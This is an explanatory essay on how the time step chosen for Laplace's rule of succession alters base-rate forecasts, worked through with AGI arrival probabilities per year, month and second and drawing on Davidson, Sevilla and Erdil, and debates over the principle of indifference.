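# How the choice of time step changes base-rate forecasts of rare events, with AGI timelines per year and per second as the example

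## The rule of succession and its use for events that have never happened

A base rate is a starting probability that a forecaster takes from how often an event, or events like it, has happened, before considering the details of the case. Most events have some past successes to count, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) has none. A forecaster can still count the failures and use Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, to calculate a probability from them, but must first decide what counts as one failure. If 2026 ends without AGI, a forecaster who starts from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop from which most people date the field of AI, will count 70 failed years. Another who divides the same period into seconds will count about 2.2 billion failures. If both use the rule in its ordinary form, they will give different odds of AGI by the end of 2036. They have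 exactly the same evidence, so it is far from obvious that this difference is justified.

Here, AGI means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition comes from *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### Trials, priors and rates

A trial is one opportunity for the event to happen. It succeeds if the event happens and fails otherwise. In the simplest model, every trial has the same unknown probability of success, p. The prior is what the forecaster believes about p before seeing any results. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results to give the posterior.

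If we divided successes by trials instead of using the rule of succession, a few failures would be enough to rule out any future success. Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the example of a handful of trials that all fail. The fraction is then 0, which implies that the next trial has no chance of success, a rash conclusion from so few trials.

Coin tosses come already divided into trials. Earthquakes don't, and nor does the arrival of a technology, since either could come at any moment. For such events the natural quantity is a rate, λ, the expected number of events per unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use it to restate the forecasting problem in continuous time. If λ is known and constant, the chance of no event during a time t is e^(−λt). A forecaster who wants trials anyway can cut time into steps of length Δ, and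 then the chance of success in one step is

p = 1 − e^(−λΔ),

which is very nearly λΔ when the step is short. At a rate of 0.01 per year, p is just under 1% if the step is a year and about 3 in 10 billion if the step is a second. So λ belongs to the event alone, while p depends on the event and the step together.

### The sunrise problem

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days must assign a probability to its not rising tomorrow. To match the AGI case, we count a morning without a sunrise as a "success". The N sunrises are then N failures in a row, and we want the probability of a first success on the next trial.

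Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the argument from Thomas Bayes, whose essay Richard Price published in 1764, to Laplace, who apparently found the method independently ten years later. The sunrise example goes back at least to David Hume, who in 1739 thought it ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Price used the example to dispute this. In the twentieth century, W. E. Johnson and Bruno de Finetti gave the rule a firmer justification.

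Laplace represented ignorance by a uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. William Feller's textbook derivation, which Cut the Knot follows, illustrates this with 101 urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or blue. The first urn has no red balls, the second has one, and so on up to an urn that is all red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. Drawing red counts as success. Before the first draw, the chance of red is 1/2, by symmetry. If the first ball is blue, it rules out the all-red urn and makes the all-blue urn twice as probable as the half-and-half one, and the chance of red on the next draw falls to about 1/3. Each further blue ball lowers that chance.

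With infinitely many urns the sums become integrals, and the steps are short. For a given p, the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaged over the uniform prior, this comes to

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1).

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the posterior density of p, which is (N + 1)(1 − p)^N. It piles up near zero as N grows. The chance that the next trial fails as well is the average of (1 − p) under that posterior:

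(N + 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(N+1) dp = (N + 1)/(N + 2).

The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(N + 2). If s of the N trials succeeded, the same steps give the general rule, (s + 1)/(N + 2).

The rule of succession gives the fraction of trials that were successes, computed as if the forecaster had seen two extra trials before the record began, a virtual success and a virtual failure. If a day without a sunrise counts as a success, eight sunrises are eight failures. Adding the two virtual trials makes one success in ten trials, so the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is 1/10. Before the record begins, there are only the two virtual trials, so the chance is 1/2. This first-trial probability causes considerable problems, which are discussed later.

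Laplace put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. His calculation covers only what a person who knows nothing else can infer from repetition. People have mocked him for it ever since, but Zabell points out that they usually overlook Laplace's qualification.

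### Looking several trials ahead

A forecast of AGI by 2036 needs more than the chance for next year. The forecaster has to chain the rule, and each link in the chain assumes that all the earlier trials failed, so each one starts from a slightly longer record of failure. After N failures, the probability of no success in the next n trials is

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + n)/(N + n + 1).

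Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. What remains is

P(no success in the next n trials) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1),

and so the probability of at least one success is n/(N + n + 1).

Zabell derives the chained formula more quickly. Under a uniform prior, every number of successes in m trials, from 0 to m, is equally likely. There are m + 1 such numbers, so the chance of no success in m trials is 1/(m + 1). Dividing the chance of no success in N + n trials, 1/(N + n + 1), by the chance of no success in the first N, 1/(N + 1), gives (N + 1)/(N + n + 1), which is the chained formula.

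The formula is easier to use as odds. If N trials have all gone the same way, the odds that the next n will too are N + 1 to n. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reprints a passage in which the Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan puts it this way. In his example, 100 trials have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, so the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining trials going the same way. De Morgan admitted that this clashes with common sense but defended it, arguing that common sense draws on knowledge that the calculation deliberately leaves out.

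The odds form also implies that a run that has lasted N trials has a 50% chance of lasting at least another N + 1. If each year of AI research counts as one trial, then after 70 failed years the 50% point is 71 years away, at the end of 2097. Zabell applies the rule to Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises and finds a 0.56 chance that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years. (Keynes had reported another writer's figure of no more than 2/3.) The rule makes tomorrow's sunrise all but certain, yet it gives a probability close to one half for the next few millennia because the small daily chance of failure adds up over nearly one and a half million days.

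### Davidson's calculation for AGI

Davidson applied the rule to AGI with a calendar year as the trial. By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without success, so N = 64. From there to the end of 2036 is 16 years, so n = 16. The chance of failure in the first of those years is 65/66, in the second 66/67, and so on through 80/81. The product is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036. (Davidson prints the last factor as 81/82, one year too many, but the rounded answer is the same.)

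The yearly chance falls over the period, and ignoring this raises the forecast. A forecaster who calculated 1/66 for 2021 and used it unchanged for all 16 years would get nearly 22%. The overestimate is modest here because 16 further failures add little to a record of 64. It would be large with a short record and a long horizon.

Davidson calculated the 20% to show what goes wrong with the rule, and did not believe the figure himself. The uniform prior makes the first trial 50% likely to succeed, so anyone applying the rule in 1956 would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Those probabilities are unreasonable for an ambitious research project that has just begun. This early optimism still inflates the forecast in 2020. In this calculation, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come yet, but a forecaster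 in 1956 already had reason for doubt because hard projects usually take a long time. Accounting for that lowers the figure for 2036. Davidson's replacement for the rule does this by starting from a much lower first-trial probability.

His later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, generalizes this complaint. In his experience, the rule nearly always overstates the chance of an unprecedented event because it ignores what people already knew at the start. He makes one exception, which seems fair, for cases where the length of the record is the main evidence. The 20% is therefore best read as a worked example of the method, with sound arithmetic but a questionable prior.

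### What the rule takes for granted

Zabell cites a remark by the statistician R. A. Fisher that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so a critic of a particular application has to show that the case does not meet them. AGI fits most of these assumptions poorly.

The first assumption is that p is unknown but constant, so it is the same in 1957 as in 2026. Davidson calls this unrealistic. De Finetti restated the model without an unknown p by using exchangeable trials, in which the probability of a sequence of results depends only on the number of successes, not their order. He proved that an endless sequence of exchangeable trials behaves exactly as if it had a fixed, unknown p, so the two assumptions are nearly equivalent. For AGI, exchangeability means that someone in 1956 would have considered a success in 1957 and a success in 2026 equally likely. Few people would accept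 that as a description of research, where later work builds on earlier work. To get Laplace's rule, the forecaster must also assume a uniform prior, and a different prior would give a different rule.

The rule also needs a start date from which to count failures. Davidson asks for a date such that failure before it tells the forecaster very little about the chances after it. Sometimes the date is obvious. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, which could not have collapsed before it was built. The right date is less clear for AI research. When Davidson changed only the start date in the Laplace calculation, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to 7% with a start in 1800, around the industrial revolution, and rose to 43% with a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. With a start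 in 1956, the record of failures lowers the forecast but is too short to make it negligible.

Davidson chose a trial length of one year for ease of exposition and says the choice is arbitrary. Let T be the record, the time already observed, and t the horizon, the future period that the forecast covers. If the time step Δ is the length of one trial, the number of past failures is N = T/Δ and the number of trials to come is n = t/Δ. In the running example, T is 70 years and t is 10 years, so the forecaster who counts years has N = 70 and n = 10, and the one who counts seconds has about 2.2 billion and 316 million. Shrinking the step increases N and n by the same factor but does not change the 1 in (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). That 1 stands for the virtual failure, which lasts a year for the first forecaster and a second for the other.

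## What the forecast becomes when the step is a year, a month or a second

To see how much the length of the virtual failure matters, put T/Δ for N and t/Δ for n in the chance of at least one success, n/(N + n + 1), then multiply the top and bottom by Δ. The chance that the event happens within the next t, after a record T without it, is

t/(T + t + Δ).

T, t and Δ can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one. The odds in favor of the event are t to T + Δ. Counting in years therefore has the same effect as adding a year to the record of failure, while counting in seconds adds only a second, so a longer step always gives a lower forecast.

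The horizon can be a fractional number of steps. The integral behind the rule, ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^x dp = 1/(x + 1), holds for any positive x. If the event can happen at any moment, at a constant rate, the formula also applies to a month or a second within a yearly step.

### Ada and Byron

Sevilla and Erdil introduce the problem with an invented region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. The local architects want to know whether the next decade will be quiet too. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the past decade as one failed trial. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, so she puts the chance of a quiet decade at 2/3. Byron, her assistant, treats the same decade as ten failed one-year trials. He multiplies the chances that each of the next ten years is quiet, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

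The formula reproduces both answers. T and t are both 10 years, so the chance of an earthquake is 10/(20 + Δ), which is 1/3 when Δ is 10 years and 10/21 when it is one year. A third seismologist who counted months would get 120/241, just under 1/2. In general, dividing the decade into N equal steps gives a chance of N/(2N + 1). This rises toward 1/2 as N grows but never reaches it, so in this example the choice of step can move the answer only between 1/3 and 1/2.

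Sevilla and Erdil call the disagreement absurd, because the probability should not depend on how finely someone divides the observations. Ada and Byron agree about everything the seismograph recorded and differ only because they started with different expectations about the first decade.

### AGI by decades, years, months and seconds

The table applies the formula to AGI, first from the 1956 start date and then after 70 years without success. Davidson calculated the ten-year figures from the start date for steps of two years, one year and one month. The other figures come from the formula.

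| Step | Chance in the first year | Chance in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 9% | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 33% | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 50% | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 92% | 99% | 12.5% |
| One second | All but about 3 in 100 million | All but about 3 in a billion | 12.5% |

The choice of step matters most at the start date. A forecaster who counts years gives AGI a 1 in 2 chance of not arriving in the first year. Counting months cuts that chance to 1 in 13, and counting seconds cuts it to about 1 in 32 million. By the end of 2026, the step makes little difference. Counting years gives 70 failures and odds of 10 to 71 that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. Counting seconds gives 2.2 billion failures and odds of 10 to 70, which is only about 0.15 percentage points higher as a probability. Even a step of ten years,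 which leaves only seven failures on record, gives a probability just over one percentage point lower than the yearly forecast.

### Sempere and Davidson on whether the unit matters

*Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (Davidson, 2021) summarizes Davidson's work on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 29 March 2021, the forecaster Nuño Sempere commented that the dependence on the unit of time was interesting but stopped mattering "once a bit of time has passed". Assuming that AGI would not arrive before 2028, he calculated a 10.4% chance of it arriving by 2036 when counting in years and 10.2% when counting in days.

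Even that small gap comes from the dates rather than the unit. Sempere's yearly calculation covered eight full years, while his daily one ran from 29 March 2028 to 1 January 2036, about 7.8 years. If both had covered the same period, the daily calculation would have given a slightly higher forecast than the yearly one.

Davidson replied two days later and agreed, but he still thought the early predictions exposed a fault in the rule. Its forecasts for the first years of effort differ greatly depending on whether a trial is a day, a year or 30 years. (For the first decade, the formula gives a 99.97%, 91% and 25% chance of success, respectively.) He traced the fault to the first trial, which the rule gives a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. His remedy is to choose the trial length and the first-trial probability together.

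Sempere also offered some support for the high starting probability. The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop were optimistic, and in their proposal they expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. Davidson doubted that even they would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year, and thought they would have been wrong to. In his list of some of the best examples of fast technological progress, the average milestone took more than 50 years. The optimism at Dartmouth could at most justify the yearly version of the rule, because nobody at the workshop thought AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first second.

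Sempere was mostly discussing a forecast made in the 2020s, and Davidson one made in 1956. In an aside that connects the two, Davidson wrote that the unit of time stops mattering only once so much time has passed that someone using the rule would strongly have expected AGI already.

The formula shows that he was right. At the start date, the rule gives the event a T/(T + Δ) chance of happening within T, and so a Δ/(T + Δ) chance of not happening. For 70 years counted in years, the chance of no AGI is 1/71, about 1.4%. Counted in seconds, it is about 1 in 2.2 billion. The step becomes negligible exactly when this chance becomes small, meaning that the rule gave almost no chance to what actually happened. The closeness of 12.3% and 12.5% is therefore not reassuring. Both figures come from priors that fit the first 70 years very badly, and the per-second prior behind the 12.5% fits far worse.

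### When the step is small enough to ignore

As the step shrinks toward zero, the odds of t to T + Δ approach t to T. The ratio between the two is

(T + Δ)/T = 1 + Δ/T.

The step's effect on the odds depends only on its length, Δ, relative to the length of the record, T, and not on the horizon. A forecaster can therefore ignore the step when Δ is small compared with T. With 70 years on record, a step of one month changes the odds by about 0.1%, a step of one year by 1.4%, and a step of ten years by 14%. Getting the odds to within 1% requires a record at least 100 steps long. The probability always changes by a smaller proportion than the odds do, so this test is stricter than necessary for the probability.

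Davidson used simulation to compare the rule, applied to yearly trials, with a Pareto distribution, the smooth curve that the rule approaches as the time step shrinks. He judged the approximation very good by 1970, after 14 failed years, and the curves almost indistinguishable by 2020. By the ratio above, the odds differed by about 7% in 1970 and 1.6% in 2020.

Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* proposes another test, that the step should be short compared with the period being forecast, but its own example counts against this. If someone tosses a coin once a week and gets four heads in a year, the estimated chance of no heads next week is 90.7%. With the same four heads, the estimate is 90.8% if the coin is tossed daily and 90.9% if it is tossed every minute. The weekly step fails the proposed test because it is as long as the period being forecast, yet it gives nearly the same estimate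 as the shorter steps because the year of data contains 52 weekly steps.

A step can also pass the same test and still distort the forecast substantially. Suppose the record is one year without the event, the horizon is a century and the step is one year. The step is only a hundredth of the horizon, but it is as long as the record, so it doubles the chance that the century passes without the event, from about 1% to about 2%.

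*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* observes that the time step matters most near the start of the record. Its example is nuclear war, counted from after 1949, when two countries had nuclear weapons. At the end of 1950, with one year on record, a forecaster would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1951 at 1/3 by years, 48% by months and almost exactly 1/2 by seconds. After the 73 years that the post counts, the time step makes little difference, and the chance for the following year is 1 in 75 by years and 1 in 74 by seconds.

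Another argument about units came from confusing a short record with a long one. Sempere used the rule, with a year as the trial, to predict how many of 206 mathematical conjectures would be solved in the following years. A commenter objected that the rule contains no information about how long a year is, and predicted that switching to months would make every waiting time 12 times shorter. The reply gave the example of a conjecture posed 20 years earlier. The rule gave it a 4.5% chance of being solved in the next year with yearly trials and 4.8% with monthly ones.

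The commenter then withdrew the objection, having wrongly assumed that all the conjectures were new. The objection would have been correct for new conjectures. When T is zero, the formula reaches even odds at t = Δ, which is one month for a forecaster who counts in months and one year for one who counts in years. After 20 years without a proof, even odds are 20 years and one month away for the first forecaster and 21 years away for the second.

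This assumes that the forecaster relies only on the rule. If she also assigns some probability to the event being impossible, the time step can affect her forecast even after a long record.

### Converting a forecast from one period to another

After 70 years of failed attempts, the chance of AGI is about 1 in 2.2 billion in the next second and about 1.4% in the next year. These are the same forecast, though the first number sounds much more skeptical. A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, and 31.6 million chances of 1 in 2.2 billion add up to roughly 1.4%.

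The conversion also works in the other direction. With t set to one second and Δ left at one year, the formula gives the forecaster who counts years a probability of 1 in 2.24 billion for the next second. The forecaster who counts seconds gets 1 in 2.21 billion. Their headline figures, 1 in 72 and 1 in 2.2 billion per trial, look very different only because the trials have different lengths.

Converting a forecast to a new time step keeps the forecaster's beliefs and changes only the period in question, while running the rule again with that step changes the beliefs, because it replaces the virtual failure with one of a different length. The choice hardly affects the numbers after 70 years, but it mattered a great deal in 1956. Someone counting years gave AGI a 50% chance in the first year, which by the formula implies a chance of 1/13, or about 8%, in the first month. Someone who ran the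 rule with months as trials gave the first month 50%.

Davidson calls a change of step trivial if it only divides the same quantity into finer or coarser pieces, leaving the ratio of trials between any two periods unchanged. Going from years to months is trivial in this sense. He complains that such changes still affect the rule's early forecasts, and the first month of AI research is a fair example.

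### Compounding an estimate without updating it

Adding up the chances for each second in a year works because a year is short compared with the 70-year record. Over a longer period, the forecaster has to lower the estimated chance per trial as failures accumulate. A common shortcut is to compound today's chance over all future trials without lowering it, which raised the forecast for 2021 to 2036 from 20% to nearly 22%.

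The error is larger over the 70 years after 2026. With a step of one year, the rule gives a 70/141 chance of AGI in that period, or about 50%. A forecaster who keeps the 2027 chance of 1/72 for every year gets 1 − (71/72)^70, or about 62%. Her forecast is inconsistent because, under the rule, the chance for 2028 should be lower if 2027 passes without AGI.

Over only 10 years the shortcut gives 13.1% where the rule gives 12.3%. Over 700 years it gives 99.99%, against 91%.

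Entropic Thoughts explains the direction of the error with a trick coin that has landed heads 10 times in 14 tosses. The rule gives heads a chance of 11/16 on the next toss, and squaring that gives 47% for two heads in a row. But if the next toss is heads, that is further evidence that the coin favors heads, so the chance of heads on the following toss rises to 12/17. The correct product is 48.5%. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that when p is uncertain, the square of its average is lower than the average of its square. Compounding a fixed estimate therefore makes every long run of the same outcome look less likely than it is. When the run consists of failures, the forecaster underestimates the chance that nothing happens and overestimates the chance of the event.

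With short steps, the shortcut approaches 1 − e^(−t/T), while the rule approaches t/(T + t). When the horizon is much shorter than the record, both are close to t/T and differ by about (t/T)²/2. Sempere used the first expression in his comment to Davidson. He correctly pointed out that the yearly and daily calculations both converge on it quickly, but it is the limit of the shortcut, not of the rule. If he had updated after each step, his 10.4% and 10.2% would have been 9.9% and 9.8%. The shortcut changed his forecast more than the choice of unit could have. It also accounts for about a third of the gap between 4.5% and 4.8% in the conjecture example, where the chained rule gives 4.7% with monthly steps.

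The shortcut of compounding a fixed chance is safer when the record contains many events, because the rate is then known more precisely. Sevilla and Erdil use the example of large earthquakes in Chile, which had 14 of magnitude 8 or above from 1906 to 2022. Compounding a fixed yearly chance of 12% gives a 38.3% chance of no such earthquake over the next seven and a half years, while the full calculation gives 39.5%. The difference is about one percentage point, compared with more than 12 for the AGI forecast over 70 years, even though both periods are long enough to expect roughly one event at the current estimated rate.

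A profile called Laplace on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting site, applies the rule to any question with a spreadsheet formula that uses the shortcut. The formula treats each day as a trial and correctly uses the rule to get the chance for a single day. It then subtracts that chance from 1, raises the result to the power of the number of days until the question closes, and subtracts that from 1, which keeps the daily chance the same for the whole period. The formula uses the current date each time the spreadsheet recalculates, so the estimate falls as days pass without the event, but no single forecast accounts for this in advance.

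For a question that closes in six months, about an event absent for ten years, the spreadsheet and the rule give nearly the same forecast, 4.9% and 4.8%. They differ more for AGI over longer periods. Starting from the end of 2026, the spreadsheet would give 13.3% for the next 10 years, compared with 12.5% under the rule, and 63% for the next 70 years, compared with 50%. For an event that has never happened, the corrected probability is the number of days left until the question closes, divided by the sum of the days on record, the days left and one.

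## Why the step matters: each one assumes a different waiting time

Laplace's rule starts by treating every value of p, the chance of success within one step, as equally likely. A forecaster who switches from years to seconds therefore replaces a uniform prior on the chance per year with a uniform prior on the chance per second. This changes her starting assumption about how quickly the event tends to happen, as well as how she divides up the record.

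### From a uniform chance to an exponential rate

To compare these opinions, we can restate them in terms of the rate, λ, which does not depend on the step. At a constant rate, p = 1 − e^(−λΔ). Under a uniform prior, the probability that p lies below any given value is simply that value. Since λ is below some rate r only when p is below 1 − e^(−rΔ),

P(λ < r) = 1 − e^(−rΔ).

This is an exponential distribution with density Δe^(−Δλ) and mean 1/Δ. A uniform prior on the chance per step is therefore the same as an exponential prior on the rate, with a mean of one event per step. Someone who counts in years starts with a mean rate of one event per year, and someone who counts in seconds starts with about 31.6 million per year.

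Hard problems are unlikely under both priors. The yearly prior gives a probability of about 1% that AGI has a rate below 0.01 per year, which would make the average wait longer than a century. With a step of a month, the probability is 1 in 1,200, and with a step of a second it is about 1 in 3.2 billion. A forecaster who chose seconds for precision would have almost ruled out a slow project before it started.

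### The prior median wait

Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of no event within a time t at a known rate, over the exponential prior gives the chance of no event as the forecaster sees it at the start date:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × Δe^(−Δλ) dλ = Δ/(Δ + t).

This equals 1/2 when t = Δ. So under Laplace's rule, the prior median wait, τ, is always one step, where τ is the time within which the forecaster gave the event a 50% chance at the start date. Counting by years assumes that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year, and counting by seconds assumes it had that chance of arriving within one second.

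The rest of the curve scales with the step. It gives a 10% chance of success within a ninth of a step, 90% within nine steps and 99% within 99 steps. For a forecaster who counts years, those times are about six weeks, nine years and 99 years. For one who counts seconds, all three are under two minutes. The curve also has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite for any step. Because of this tail, a prior that made AGI likely within seconds can still produce an ordinary-looking forecast after 70 years of failure.

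A record of length T without the event multiplies the prior density by e^(−λT). The result is another exponential distribution, now with mean 1/(T + τ), and the chance of the event within the next t becomes

t/(T + t + τ).

This is the earlier formula with τ in place of Δ. It no longer depends on the time step, because a forecaster can choose τ separately from the unit she counts in. To count in seconds but keep a median wait of one year, she gives the first second a chance of about 1 in 31.6 million instead of 1/2. Updating every second, she gets 12.3% for AGI by the end of 2036, the same as if she had counted in years.

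A year and a second are both much shorter than 70 years, but a realistic τ might not be. If the forecaster had given AGI an even chance of arriving within 50 years of 1956 (an illustrative figure), she would now put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 10/130, or 7.7%.

Entropic Thoughts explains the effect of finer steps differently, as giving the data more influence on the estimate relative to the uniform prior. The prior does carry less weight with shorter steps, but that doesn't mean it is more neutral.

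Other priors have the same problem as the uniform prior. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also applies its criticisms to other priors meant to express ignorance, such as the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on values of p near 0 and 1. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* proposes a mixture that includes Laplace's prior but adds weight to simple fractions and to values of exactly 0 and 1. Both alternatives are symmetric between success and failure, so they still give the first trial even odds, and the median wait is still one step, whatever the step's length.

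### What the record can say about the wait

Sevilla and Erdil say their two seismologists disagree because they started with different priors. Before looking at the seismograph, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron, who used yearly trials, gave it 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1/11.

The quiet decade is evidence about which prior was better, because it was 5.5 times as probable under Ada's as under Byron's. Someone who had thought the two equally credible beforehand should now favor Ada's by 11 to 2.

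For AGI the difference is much larger. The record of 70 years without success is about 31 million times as probable under the yearly prior as under the per-second one. A τ of 70 years fits better still, giving that record a probability of 1/2, and a τ of 1,000 years gives it 93%. As long as the event has not happened, a longer τ always fits the record better than a shorter one. Failures can therefore be strong evidence against a short τ, but they can't identify the right one. For that, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as how long comparable projects took.

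### Two uniform priors that contradict each other

A forecaster might hope to avoid choosing τ by being equally open-minded about the chance per year and the chance per month. She can't do both. Let s be the chance that a month passes without AGI. At a constant rate, the chance that a whole year passes without it is s^12. If the yearly chance of success is uniform, so is the yearly chance of failure, s^12, and for any x between 0 and 1

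P(s < x) = P(s^12 < x^12) = x^12.

The density of s is therefore 12x^11, which is concentrated near 1. The monthly chance of success, p = 1 − s, has density 12(1 − p)^11. This is the Beta(1, 12) distribution, from a standard family of priors for an unknown probability that includes the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The average of p under Beta(1, 12) is 1/13, so a forecaster with a uniform prior on the yearly chance of success must give the first month a 1/13 chance. If she also has a uniform prior on the monthly chance, she must give that same month a 1/2 chance.

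Starting from the month leads to the same conflict. If the monthly chance of success is uniform, the yearly chance has a Beta(1, 1/12) distribution, with an average of 12/13 instead of the 1/2 that a uniform yearly chance would give.

Sevilla and Erdil summarize Jonas Moss's method for converting a prior between time units. The forecaster chooses a natural unit, puts a uniform prior on the chance that it passes without the event, and raises that chance to a power to convert it to another unit. The exponent in their summary does not match the Beta distribution printed beside it, so anyone who uses the method should rederive the formula. Suppose the natural unit is a day and the forecaster wants to work in hours. The chance that an hour passes without the event is the 24th root of the chance that a day does, so a uniform prior for the day gives Beta(24, 1) for the hour, with an average of 24/25.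 The printed formula uses 1/24 both as the exponent and in the Beta distribution, which gives Beta(1/24, 1) and an average of only 1/25.

Applying the conversion correctly makes forecasts in days and hours agree. But as Sevilla and Erdil point out, someone still has to choose which unit gets the uniform prior, and that choice fixes τ.

### Why a rule without a unit cannot give a waiting time

Dimensional analysis gives the same conclusion without Beta distributions. Laplace's rule turns a count of successes and failures into a probability, and neither the count nor the probability has units of time. To get a waiting time in years or seconds, the forecaster has to supply a length of time. At the start date, the step is the only length available, so every wait the rule predicts must be a fixed multiple of it. That is why the median wait is one step and the 90% point is nine steps, whether a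 step is a second or a century.

The commenter who objected to Sempere's forecasts for mathematical conjectures made this argument, writing that nothing in the calculation specifies how long a second is. The objection failed for those forecasts only because the conjectures already had long records, and the commenter withdrew it. After T years without the event, the median further wait is T + τ, where τ is the time step, so when T is much longer than τ, the wait depends almost entirely on the length of the record.

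The commenter rightly did not withdraw the general point about dimensions, which also applies to continuous time. A version of the rule with no unit can work once there is a record, but it can't predict a brand-new event unless the prior sets a time-scale.

### The principle of indifference

Doubts about the uniform prior predate Laplace's use of it. Richard Price, quoted by Zabell, reports that Bayes came to think some readers might not find his postulate reasonable. Bayes therefore moved his reasons for it into a separate note, so that a dispute about them would not affect the mathematics. He had at least some of his results by the late 1740s but died in 1761 without publishing them, and some later writers, including Fisher, have attributed the delay to these doubts.

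The postulate is a case of what the economist John Maynard Keynes later named the principle of indifference: if we know of no reason to favor one alternative over another, we should give them equal probabilities. Keynes also warned that the rule as it stood could lead to contradictions. These arise because whoever applies the rule has to decide what the alternatives are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adapts a well-known example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The same information about the factory gives three different probabilities that the next cube has a side of no more than half a foot, depending on what we assume is equally likely. If every length is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of no more than a quarter of a square foot, so if every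 face area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is no more than an eighth of a cubic foot, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

Years and months conflict in the same way, with a twelfth power in place of a square or a cube. The probability that the monthly chance of AGI is above 1/2 is 1/2 if the monthly chance is uniformly distributed, but (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096, if the yearly chance is.

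Starting with rates doesn't remove the difficulty. Norton's *Problems for Probability* uses the example of a book whose color we don't know. A uniform prior over wavelengths gives the range from 400 to 500 nanometers the same probability as the range from 600 to 700. A uniform prior over frequencies gives the first range more than twice the probability of the second, because it covers more than twice as wide a range of frequencies. Rates and average waits have the same reciprocal relationship as frequencies and wavelengths. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the average wait for an event is between 10 and 100 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the waits, there is a 56% chance that the average is above 50 years. If she spreads it evenly over the corresponding rates, from 0.01 to 0.1 per year, the chance is 11%.

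### Replies to the paradox

One possible solution is to apply the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities. If two coins are on a table, dividing the possibilities into no heads, one head and two heads suggests a probability of 1/3 each. Splitting the one-head case by which coin shows heads gives four cases, with a probability of 1/4 each. Norton replies that these four cases are equally likely only if somebody tossed the coins fairly and independently. If a collector had put the coins on display, one head and one tail might be the most probable arrangement, because it shows both sides.

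A further problem is that continuous quantities, such as color and time, can always be divided more finely. For AGI, finer time steps also make the prior steadily worse, because the median wait shrinks toward zero.

Another reply is that the question is incomplete. Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. He got 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how he picked the chord, and concluded that the question was badly posed. Asking how soon an untried project will succeed is also badly posed if the forecaster supplies no information about time. She needs to add a time-scale before the question has an answer.

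Some critics of the principle say she should give a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1, or decline to give any. Suppose she gives a range by letting τ be any positive length of time. In 1956, the chance of AGI within ten years was 10/(10 + τ), which could be almost anything from 0 to 1. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next ten is 10/(80 + τ), which can be arbitrarily close to 0 but is always below 12.5% for exponential priors. The per-second forecast is just under that limit.

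Norton accepts that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them, but denies that probabilities can always represent this. On his view, in complete ignorance, every outcome that is neither logically certain nor logically impossible has the same support. "AGI arrives in 1957" would then have no more support than "AGI arrives in January 1957", even though the year includes the month. Probabilities can't work this way, because the chance for the year has to be the sum of the chances for its months. Norton's view may describe complete ignorance accurately, but it doesn't give a forecaster odds to bet at.

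The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring that problems involving the same knowledge get the same probabilities. To apply this requirement, we find every way of restating a problem that leaves our knowledge unchanged, then look for a prior that gives consistent probabilities across all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sometimes leaves a single answer, but not always.

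If the forecaster has no idea of the time-scale, restating the problem in months instead of years gives her no new information, so her prior on the rate λ should have the same form in both units. Sevilla and Erdil show that only a density proportional to 1/λ meets this condition. The total area under that density is infinite, so it gives no median wait and no forecast for the first year, as we would expect from the argument from dimensions.

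The symmetry also has to hold for AGI. A forecaster in 1956 knew that nobody could write even a simple program in a second, so she was not equally ignorant about seconds and decades.

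## Deciding what to count: real trials, calendar time or research effort

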